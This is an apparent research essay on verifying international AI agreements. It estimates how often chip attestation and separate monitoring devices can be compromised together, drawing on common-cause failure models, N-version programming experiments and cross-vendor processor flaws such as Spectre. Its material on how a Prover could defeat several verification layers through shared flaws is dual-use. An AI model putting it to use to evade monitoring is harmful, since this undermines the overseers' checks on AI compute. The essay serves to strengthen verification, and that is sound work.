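# Cross-vendor hardware vulnerabilities as evidence on correlated compromise in AI verification

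## Trusted hardware in AI verification and the common-cause fraction

AI verification means checking whether a state or company keeps to agreed rules on how it develops and uses AI. A rule might require safety tests before anyone deploys a new model at scale. Most proposals concentrate on the specialised chips that train and run large models, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The party being checked is the Prover, and the party checking it is the Verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their Prover may be a company or a government, and their Verifier a government body or a third party.

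The Prover normally owns the chips and the building that houses them, so it can open the cases, swap parts and probe circuits at leisure. A Verifier therefore has good reason not to rely on a single device. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them call for verification functions inside the AI chip, and the same four call for separate devices that monitor the chip from outside. The second safeguard is worth adding only if a Prover who has defeated one still has most of the work of defeating the other ahead of it. Past hardware flaws are evidence on this question, since some, most famously Spectre, affected processors from several competing companies at once.

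### Remote attestation and the devices involved

A Verifier far from the data centre cannot see which software a chip is running. Remote attestation is meant to solve this by having the device send a signed statement of what it is and what it runs, which the Verifier can check. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces most internet standards, describes the general scheme.

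For remote attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key, the attestation key, into the chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts up, a small program in read-only memory runs first and measures the next program, the bootloader, before handing over to it. The measurement is in practice a hash, a short string of digits that changes if a single bit of the program changes. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for an application. The device signs the measurements with the attestation key, usually together with a random number that the distant party has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The distant party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurements against a list of known-good values. If both match, it has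 grounds for believing that a genuine chip is running the expected software.

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the credibility of digital claims typically depends on trusting every layer of hardware and software that supports them. Attestation concentrates much of that trust in one secret, the attestation key. Anyone who obtains it can sign any measurements, from any machine, and the remote party will see a valid statement. The manufacturer's certificate is another weak point, because in a dispute between rival states the manufacturer may answer to the Prover's government.

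Most of this work today relies on two kinds of hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or firmware acting as one, that stores keys and signs measurements of what a computer has booted. As Birkholz and colleagues note, another component has to supply those measurements, so a sound TPM will sign false values if an attacker controls that component.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to stay secure even if the operating system or the machine's owner is hostile. Vendors sell it as Confidential Computing. In an AI agreement, a TEE could let a Prover and a Verifier who distrust each other run a joint test. Both read the test program in advance, then the Prover supplies its encrypted model and the Verifier supplies its encrypted test questions. The protected area runs the agreed program and releases only a signed result, which may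 be just a pass or fail. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions for AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of these in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

Monitoring devices are separate pieces of hardware that observe an AI chip and infer its behaviour from outside. They include power sensors, cameras, network taps (which copy some of the data passing between servers) and management controllers (small always-on computers that administrators use to run servers remotely). For example, if a cluster draws more power than its declared work needs, it may be running something undeclared. Most of these devices contain their own processors, firmware and keys, and may attest to their own state, so they can have the same sorts of flaw as the chip they monitor.

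### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort more than twenty verification mechanisms into six layers. In the on-chip layer, security features in the AI chip sign records of what the chip has computed. Two layers use off-chip devices, one built around network taps and the other around analog sensors such as power meters, backed by trusted computers that re-run samples of the declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services. A full version of any one layer is supposed to check that declared large-scale computing (thousands of high-end chips running for months) matches the Prover's description and follows the rules, and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared.

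The paper calls the layers "largely independent", and much of its optimism depends on that claim. Its case for the regime is that several imperfect layers can still be strong together, which holds only if they tend to fail on different occasions. It says the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and it describes the record of on-chip security as mixed at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies (a root of trust is the small piece of hardware or code that all later checks rely on).

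Some of the independence between layers is easy to accept. The paper groups mechanisms by the assumptions they share, so that each layer fails in its own way. A power meter and a whistleblower share almost no weakness that one trick could exploit. Links between layers can even help the Verifier. Planting a flaw in a chip design requires people, any of whom might talk, and one interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told the researchers that many staff would by default know about a change to an existing design.

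The three technical layers are less distinct from one another. All three consist of electronics running firmware, mostly inside the Prover's building. Both off-chip layers also need trusted computers to analyse the data they collect, and a regime that built one shared cluster to save money would make both layers depend on it. The most important pair is the AI chip's attestation and a monitoring device beside it, because the device is there largely to compensate for flaws in the chip.

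### The common-cause fraction

Harack and colleagues give an example in which a Prover has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another. They calculate the Prover's chance of getting past both as 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, and note that this assumes the two mechanisms are fully independent.

Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear and chemical plants met this problem decades ago, when backup equipment kept failing along with the equipment it backed up. They usually correct for it with the beta factor, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975 in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Applied to security, the common-cause fraction, β, is the share of one component's failures or compromises whose cause also defeats the other component. It ranges from 0, where no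 shared cause defeats both components, to 1, where the second component adds no protection.

Suppose a Prover can defeat each of two layers with probability p. That probability splits into a part βp, where a single cause brings down both layers, and a part (1 − β)p, where the cause affects one layer only. The Prover gets past both if the common cause is available, or if it finds a separate way through each:

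joint probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sign is "approximately equal" because the sum counts twice the rare case in which the common cause and both separate causes are all present. The safety engineers' version averages over the time between inspections, which changes the constants and leaves the structure alone. With p = 0.1 the formula gives:

| β | One cause defeats both, βp | Two separate causes, ((1 − β)p)² | Joint probability |
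|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.0300 | 0.0049 | 0.035 |

The example with 20% and 5% reduces to the same case. For components of unequal quality, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean in the formula, which here is 0.1. They consider this adequate when the two figures are of the same order of magnitude. If a tenth of the compromises were common to both mechanisms, the 1% chance that both are compromised would rise to nearly 2%, and at three tenths it would be 3.5%.

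Even a modest β greatly raises the joint probability because the first term contains p, the second contains p squared, and p is small. At β = 0.1, common causes account for more than half of the total. Adding layers of the same kind does not fix this. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy brings the overall failure probability below that of the common cause. If three layers all fell to the same cause with β = 0.3, the third would lower the joint probability only from 0.035 to 0.030, compared with 0.010 to 0.001 under full independence.

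Engineers often use a checklist to estimate β for industrial equipment. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores factors such as physical separation, similarity of design and staff training, and gives values from 0.001 for the best arrangement to 0.30 for the worst. The checklist in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units that make decisions, and 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the decisions. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 are high by these standards.

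These ranges are a poor guide to hardware under attack, though, because valves fail by accident and a Prover chooses which flaw to look for. A Prover that must defeat both layers has good reason to look first for a flaw they share. Similarity is also a bigger problem in security than in machinery, because an attack that works on one copy of a design usually works on the rest. A value of β for attestation chips and monitoring devices has to come from the record of actual compromises.

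### Five routes to joint compromise

Reliability engineers divide a common cause into a root cause, which is the underlying fault, and a coupling factor, which makes several items susceptible to that fault (Rausand and Lundteigen). For example, a bug is a root cause, and the presence of the same buggy code in two products is a coupling factor. Five coupling factors are worth distinguishing for a pair of security devices.

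| Route | How both devices come to fall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Both contain the same code, part or key | The AI chip and the network tap use the same open-source root of trust, and that design has a bug |
| Shared design choice | Separate products adopt the same design or standard, and it is weak | Rival makers' processors all execute instructions ahead of time on a guess, which Spectre exploited |
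| Repeated mistake | Separate teams make the same implementation error independently | An Intel TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM both leaked keys through the time they took to sign, in the attack called TPM-Fail |
| Dependency | One product's security rests on the other's | A tap's reports reach the Verifier only through the server that the tap is monitoring |
| Shared adversary | One attacker holds separate flaws in both | An intelligence agency keeps one undisclosed flaw in the AI chip and another in the power sensor |

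The shared-component example could arise in practice. Baker and colleagues recommend highly vetted open-source designs for the security features of AI chips, and they also suggest simple, open-source designs for the monitoring devices, the same for all parties. Both recommendations are sensible because outsiders can examine an open design, but few such designs exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that one proposal for a guarantee processor, a separate chip that would control everything entering and leaving the AI chip, would build it on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source roots of trust. If the AI chip's designer picked the same one, the AI chip and the guarantee processor would share the part each depends on most. Whether the extra scrutiny outweighs the extra overlap depends on how many bugs the scrutiny removes.

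Dependency fits the term "common cause" least well, because many engineers reserve it for failures that arise side by side and exclude chains, where one failure produces the next. The distinction doesn't matter to a Verifier, which loses both layers either way, and the definition of β used here counts both kinds of failure. Dependency does make β asymmetric. If the tap reports through the server, every full compromise of the server can block or falsify the tap's reports, while a compromise of the tap may leave the server untouched. Birkholz and colleagues describe such an arrangement in large network routers, where one main module collects the attestations of all the others and passes them on.

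A shared adversary can compromise two devices even if they have nothing in common. Baker and colleagues design for the case in which a government may direct chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude. They suggest elsewhere that a Verifier could expose a hidden backdoor by running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, but they limit this claim to uncoordinated backdoors.

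Safety engineers give some weight to buying from different suppliers as a precaution against components failing together. Guidance cited by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists a shared manufacturer among the similarities that make this more likely, alongside shared mission, maintenance and environment. Rausand and Lundteigen's ten examples of these similarities, called coupling factors, include shared design, hardware, software, procedures and location, but not manufacturer. Two companies can license the same circuit block, buy firmware from the same vendor, implement the same standard and hire engineers who learned from the same textbooks, so having different suppliers doesn't by itself establish how independent the components are.

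## Do separately built products fail together? Models, experiments and vulnerability counts

Software engineers faced this question in the 1970s, when they looked for a way to back up a program. A second copy doesn't help, because it has the same bugs as the first. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The hope was that versions would fail independently, so two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

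### A model of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this prediction tends to fail even when the teams never communicate. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that get x wrong, so it measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random and runs both on the same input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives:

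P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, in which case it is zero.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, so no program fails on them, and the other 1% are hard, with 10% of programs failing on each. An average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, which is one in ten thousand, or a hundred times as often. This happens even though the teams have done nothing wrong, because the first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the second program fails on a tenth of hard inputs.

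That tenth is close to the common-cause fraction β for the pair. In the model it equals E[θ²] / E[θ], the average difficulty of the inputs on which programs fail. It depends on how difficult the hard inputs are and very little on how rare they are, so a very reliable pair of products can still have a high β.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs defeat only 10% of programs. Their figures give a β of about 3%, so two versions would still fail together roughly 150 times as often as independence predicts. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee made up this distribution because nobody had measured θ. Their model therefore shows that assuming independence underestimates how often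 versions fail together, but experiments are needed to find out by how much.

Hardware engineers have a nearly identical model, due to Hughes (1987), which considers operating environments instead of inputs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) compares the two models. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely than usual to fail too. But the pumps in Hughes's model share a design and differ only in small physical ways, while security devices from rival makers also differ in design.

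Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the two methods find exactly the same inputs equally hard, the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. In the example above, suppose that each method has its own hard 1% of inputs and that half of these overlap. Joint failures then fall by half, and β falls from 10% to 5%. With no overlap, the covariance is slightly negative and the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Different methods can therefore remove the excess joint failures, or even make joint failures rarer than under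 independence. But somebody has to know that different inputs are hard for the two methods, and Littlewood thought it likely that the covariance would stay positive in practice.

### The launch interceptor experiment

By the mid-1980s Airbus was using a two-program version of the idea to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depended on fifteen conditions, mostly geometric, such as whether a set of points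 fits inside a circle of a given radius.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The result was 100 standard deviations from the independence prediction, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

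Their published tables also show that the overlap was uneven. In 90 pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program, both programs failed at least once. In 54 of these pairs, the two never failed on the same input. At the other extreme, one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in all, so β for this pair is 100% in one direction and 35% in the other. Pooling all 351 pairs gives a β of just under 2%, compared with 0.05% under independence. One very unreliable program accounts for half of all failures and pulls the pooled figure down. The spread matters more than the average to someone choosing a particular pair of devices.

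About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot the case of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that these shared faults arose because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because compilers and testing catch one-off slips but leave common misconceptions behind. They did not think the specification was to blame.

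Avizienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a program of a few hundred lines allowed little diversity between versions. They also cited their own study of six versions of a flight-control program, in which identical faults were rare.

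Knight and Leveson responded to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The acceptance test was only an entry check, and the programmers had done their own testing before it. The critics' specification was 64 pages long, against six for theirs, because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which leaves less room for diversity. Above all, the critics had counted identical faults but had never tested statistically whether the programs failed together. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did run that test, on 20 versions written at four universities, and also found that failures were not independent.

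I think the reply is right on the narrow question of independence, but it leaves open how far the result applies to industrial products. Knight and Leveson conceded from the start that it might not extend to other programs. Professional teams might do better than students, but there is little evidence that experience helps. One participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, and the faults in their program overlapped with those in the program of a student who had no professional experience.

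Another possible problem is that testing removes unique faults faster than shared ones. In the critics' own study, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Later testing found five more, again including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with this effect. Littlewood raised the same worry about hardware, where better components might have a higher β, and found little hard evidence either way. If testing does have this effect, heavily tested security chips would have fewer flaws than ordinary products, but a larger proportion of those flaws would be shared.

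### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

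| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, predicted under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Most of the AI programs were better than the students', but the flawed ones had more failures in common. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one shortcut. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the agent didn't reliably remove the mistake.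 Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model families among the possible reasons. The experiment covers one small program, but it suggests that two device makers who both rely on coding agents could share more mistakes than two human teams would.

Both experiments also found that voting helps, though how much depends on the comparison. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement from voting as a fraction of the improvement expected if failures were independent. For the 1986 programs this is about 95%, since a vote of three cut the failure rate from about 700 per million to 40 and independence would have cut it to about 1. The voting system still failed some 35 times as often as independence predicts. The 95% figure is good enough for an engineer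 who wants a better autopilot, but the 35-fold gap matters to a Verifier who has relied on the product of two small probabilities.

The experiments test only two of the ways two devices can be compromised together. The programs were written separately to one specification, so they could share only a design choice or a repeated mistake, as when Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs both leaked keys through their signing times. The experiments leave out shared components and dependency, so they underestimate the overlap between products that share parts. However, every program did the same job, whereas an AI chip and a power sensor do different ones. A Verifier should therefore expect less overlap between the chip and the sensor, except in functions that both contain, such as secure start-up and signing.

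### When an attacker chooses the inputs

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that this reasoning also applies to deliberate attacks. Many security engineers doubt this, because attackers choose what they do and one who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. The paper replies that the system's owner is still uncertain about when the next successful attack will come and which weakness it will use. Probability is the natural way to express that uncertainty, even for a one-off event.

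Littlewood and Strigini concede that the estimates may be poor. Attacks by crowds of vandals produce enough data for statistical extrapolation, but for one-off attacks by hostile governments it is "close to impossible". An international AI agreement is closer to the second case, since the Prover may be a state. Littlewood and Strigini think the models are still useful for comparing designs, because a statement such as "design A is better than design B" can hold over a wide range of guesses about the parameters.

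The models need changing in several places. The averages above assume inputs that arrive by chance, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability measured under one pattern of use doesn't carry over to another. An attacker concentrates on the inputs most likely to work. To apply Eckhardt and Lee's model to attacks, let x stand for an attack technique and θ(x) for the proportion of products that it defeats. A Prover who must get past two devices will start with the techniques that defeat the most products. In Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, moving from the average failure to the hardest inputs raises β from about 3% to 10%. In hardware the top of the range could be far higher, since some techniques work against nearly every fast processor.

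An attacker can also use a different input on each device. In the 1986 experiment, four programs confused cosines with angles. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. That is more than 30 times what independence predicts, but a small share of the failures the mistake caused. An attacker who found the mistake in one program could look for it in the others and build a separate input for each. This would count toward β as defined here, because the same cause compromises both devices. Counts of coincident failures therefore understate the overlap that an attacker could use.

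The third change concerns time. Littlewood and Strigini separate the first successful attack from those that follow, because once attackers know of a hole they may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it. If two devices share a flaw and someone discovers it in one, the security of the other depends on whether its maker repairs it before the Prover tries the same idea there.

Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish three ways of designing redundant defences. Designers can keep the two developments separate, which at best makes their failures independent. They can force the developments to differ, which can in principle do better than independence. Or they can make each defence strong against whatever is most likely to get past the other. An analog power sensor beside an attesting AI chip comes close to the third approach, since stealing the chip's attestation key doesn't change how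 much power the chip draws. The advantage shrinks if the sensor reports through the same kind of digital electronics as the chip's.

### Counts from vulnerability databases

Students' programs differ greatly from commercial products, and some researchers have counted real vulnerabilities instead of running experiments. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) compared eleven operating systems, including versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD, using about fifteen years of records from the US National Vulnerability Database. For each of the 55 possible pairs, they counted the vulnerabilities listed for both systems. Related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many, while several pairs from different families shared very few.

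The counts depended heavily on which flaws the researchers included. When they dropped flaws in bundled applications and flaws that need local access to the machine, the number of shared vulnerabilities per pair fell by 56% on average, and more than half of the pairs had at most one left. A 2014 study by the same group extended the records to 18 years and reached much the same conclusion, that choosing operating systems carefully avoids most shared vulnerabilities.

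This is the most encouraging evidence in the section for anyone who hopes to get independence by mixing suppliers, but I would discount it for AI verification. The filter suits a server in a locked room that attackers reach over a network. A Prover owns the machine, so flaws that need local access are among the first it would use, and the unfiltered counts are the better guide. A shared entry in the database also usually means shared code or a shared protocol. If two teams make the same mistake separately, the flaws often receive separate vulnerability numbers and look independent. Finally, a researcher who finds a flaw in one system doesn't always check the others, so a low count can reflect a lack of searching.

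### Certified products and inherited errata

Unlike vulnerability counts, certification records show which products contain which others. Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate security products, from smartcard chips to databases. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) collected the documents for all 5,394 products certified by November 2023 and found 2,712 references to other certified products. They then trained a classifier to separate references to reused components from references to earlier versions of the same product. The classifier is wrong in about 10% of cases.

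Reuse is common among smartcard products, 62% of which reuse at least one other certified product. The figure is 12% for related devices, which include trusted-computing products, and under 3% for everything else. The ten most reused smartcard products, all chips and often supplied with a cryptographic library, underlie 23% of the smartcard products with valid certificates. The most widely reused product in the collection is an Infineon chip that 77 other products depend on directly or indirectly. It included the library that caused ROCA, a 2017 flaw that made many RSA keys crackable.

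Janovsky and colleagues checked by hand the references in 15 clusters of related products to see how far a flaw in such a chip would spread. They left out the largest cluster, of 707 products, because it was too big to check. In 69% of cases the product contained the whole referenced component, so a critical flaw would probably spread to it. Widely reused products also tended to have somewhat higher assurance ratings. Choosing highly rated products is sensible for each buyer but concentrates the risk for everyone.

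These figures measure opportunities for shared failure, not actual compromises. The 69% applies to products already known to be linked, so it is not an estimate of β for two arbitrary devices. The low figures outside smartcards are weak evidence of independence, because the documents mention only certified components. Two network devices could run the same uncertified open-source code and the records would not show it. A Verifier should ask what chip is inside each of two monitoring devices before giving the pair credit for having different makers.

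Even a complete list of shared parts would give only a lower bound on the beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and calculate it from the components the two share. They note that auditors with no common component would still miss the same hard cases, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies.

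Processor errata, the lists of known design bugs that chip makers publish after launch, are the closest of these records to the hardware in question. *RemembERR* (Solt, Jattke and Razavi, 2022) covers 2,563 errata for Intel Core and AMD processors released since 2008. The same bug often appears in the lists for several successive generations, because designers reuse circuit blocks from one product in the next. A Verifier who pairs an older chip with a newer one from the same maker therefore gets much less independence than two different models might seem to offer. The errata are weak evidence of how many flaws rival makers share, because each company describes its bugs in its own words and publishes only those it chooses to, and most errata describe malfunctions that nobody has shown to be exploitable. Measuring how often one security flaw affects several chip makers requires examining the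 flaws themselves.

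## Processor flaws across makers: Spectre, Meltdown and their successors

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let a program read data the processor should keep from it. Spectre affected fast processors from every major maker, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's. The flaws affected different makers because they had different causes, and most of the processor flaws researchers have found since divide in the same way.

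### Speculative execution

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. A program's next step often depends on such a value, for instance when it has to compare a number with a limit. Instead of waiting, a fast processor predicts the outcome from the results of earlier comparisons, saves its state and works ahead on the predicted path. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the work and has saved time; otherwise it discards the work and returns to the saved state. Engineers call this speculative execution.

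Because the processor undoes the results of instructions it ran by mistake, designers long assumed that these instructions had no bearing on security, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks*. But the processor restores only the state that programs can see directly, not the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Data that the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache, and another program can detect it because cached data takes less time to read. If the choice of what to fetch depended on a secret, the other program can work out the secret from the timing.

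Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that switching off speculation entirely would stop Spectre, but they consider the loss of speed too drastic for ordinary computers and servers. An instruction set, the published list of instructions that a processor accepts, usually leaves the design of the prediction circuits to each maker. *Spectre-BHB*, a white paper from Arm, the British company whose designs go into most phones, says that Arm's architecture doesn't describe these mechanisms and that implementations can differ. Intel, AMD and Arm therefore share the design choice of speculative execution but not the circuits that do the predicting.

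### Wrong predictions and late permission checks

Spectre exploits a processor's wrong predictions. Suppose a program keeps a list of ten items and checks every request before answering it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will also pass the check. If someone then asks for item 5,000, the processor briefly fetches whatever is at that place in the program's memory. This bypasses the software's check but breaks no hardware rule, because the program is allowed to read its own memory.

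Processors are supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading the operating system's memory. *Meltdown* (2018) showed that when an ordinary program on a vulnerable chip tries to read that memory, the processor raises the error only after other instructions have used the forbidden value. Canella and colleagues point out that a processor that keeps working after an error has this flaw only if it also passes the real value to the instructions that follow. AMD's processors pass on a dummy value instead, and Intel has blocked the leak in its chips since the Whiskey Lake generation.

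A maker can remove Meltdown from its next chip with a fairly small change. Spectre needs coordinated changes to hardware and software, because every predictor is sometimes wrong and every program has its own checks to protect. Spectre is also more likely to affect several makers, because anyone who builds a fast processor is likely to use prediction. Meltdown depends on how each design team handles data that a program is not allowed to read, so it affects a second maker only if that maker's engineers happened to make the same mistake.

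### Which makers had which flaws

Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm that use the Arm instruction set. WikiChip's *CVE-2017-5715*, a reference page on one of the main Spectre variants, also lists Apple's phone chips, Fujitsu's SPARC processors, and IBM's POWER servers and z mainframes as affected. Kocher and colleagues described Meltdown as specific to Intel. This was slightly too narrow, since Arm listed its Cortex-A75 design as vulnerable and IBM issued Meltdown patches for POWER.

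Canella and colleagues ran the most useful comparison. They sorted the known attacks by root cause, looked for gaps in the classification, and tried the resulting variants on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm with all defences switched off. There are four Spectre variants, one for each kind of prediction. For three of them, the team tried four ways of misleading the predictor, depending on whether the attacker works from inside the victim program and whether it uses the same branch as the victim. The results for all four Spectre variants and five of the seven Meltdown variants were:

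| Variant | What goes wrong | Intel | AMD | Arm | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Wrong guess about whether a check will pass | 4 of 4 ways | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Spectre-BTB | Wrong guess about where a jump leads | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Spectre-RSB | Wrong guess about where a function returns to | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Spectre-STL | Wrong guess that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
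| Meltdown-US (the original) | Programs read the operating system's memory | Yes | No | Cortex-A75 | 2 of 3 |
| Meltdown-GP | Programs read privileged system registers | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Meltdown-BR | Late enforcement of a hardware check on list limits | Yes | Yes | No such instruction | 2 of 3 |
| Meltdown-P (Foreshadow) | Programs read cached data, including that of protected areas | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
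| Meltdown-PK | Programs bypass memory protection keys | Yes | No such feature | No such feature | 1 of 3 |

Every Spectre variant worked on all three makers' processors, but no Meltdown variant did. AMD's processors were vulnerable to only one of the seven Meltdown variants, and nobody had demonstrated that one before this study. A Prover with a Spectre-type flaw in an Intel processor could therefore count on AMD's processors having the same flaw, but for a Meltdown-type flaw the chance was about one in seven.

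The more detailed results for Spectre are less uniform. Of the 12 combinations tested across three predictors, all worked on Intel, 10 on AMD and 8 on Arm. Every combination that worked on Arm also worked on AMD, and every one that worked on AMD also worked on Intel. An attacker could therefore carry any of the techniques that worked on Arm over to Intel, but only two thirds of those that worked on Intel would carry over to Arm.

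These fractions are probably too low. Canella and colleagues suspected that some attempts on AMD and Arm processors failed because the team could not work out how their predictors index entries, and they encouraged others to keep trying. The sample was also small, with three Intel processors, two from AMD and a single Arm-based board for most of the tests.

### Flaws that stop at one maker

Many later flaws affected only one company's processors. *Branch Privilege Injection*, a 2025 paper, describes a timing error in Intel's predictors. They record the source of a prediction late, so a prediction from an ordinary program can end up with the operating system's privileges. The researchers used this to read protected memory on six generations of Intel processors with up-to-date software. The flaw came from Intel's implementation of a defence against Spectre, so other makers' processors would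 not necessarily share it.

Two makers can also adopt the same defence and have it fail for different reasons. Intel and AMD both added an instruction, the Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier, meant to erase predictions when the processor switches between programs. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) reports that on two recent Intel designs the barrier left some predictions in place because of a bug in the microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. On certain AMD processors the problem was which predictions the instruction was specified to erase. Under a strict count, these are two root causes and add nothing to β. But the same researchers found both, and a failure in one company's barrier could easily prompt someone to examine the other's.

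Oracle, which has to protect its own systems on both Intel and AMD chips, says the two companies' predictors behave alike in some respects but rely on company-specific mechanisms in others, so a variant that affects one doesn't necessarily affect the other. The general technique of misleading a predictor carries over reliably between makers, while a flaw in one particular circuit usually doesn't.

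### New cross-maker variants in 2026

Attacks that work across makers have continued despite eight years of defences. In September 2026 VUSec, a security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, announced an attack on just-in-time compilers, which translate code into processor instructions while a program is running. Web browsers and the Linux operating system both contain them. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that when such a compiler replaces a piece of code with new code in the same place, the processor may apply its predictions about the old code to the new.

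Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors the group tested had the weakness. The processor makers responded that suitable defences already exist and that software should use them. Linux and Oracle have since changed their software, while Mozilla chose to focus on separating websites from each other in Firefox.

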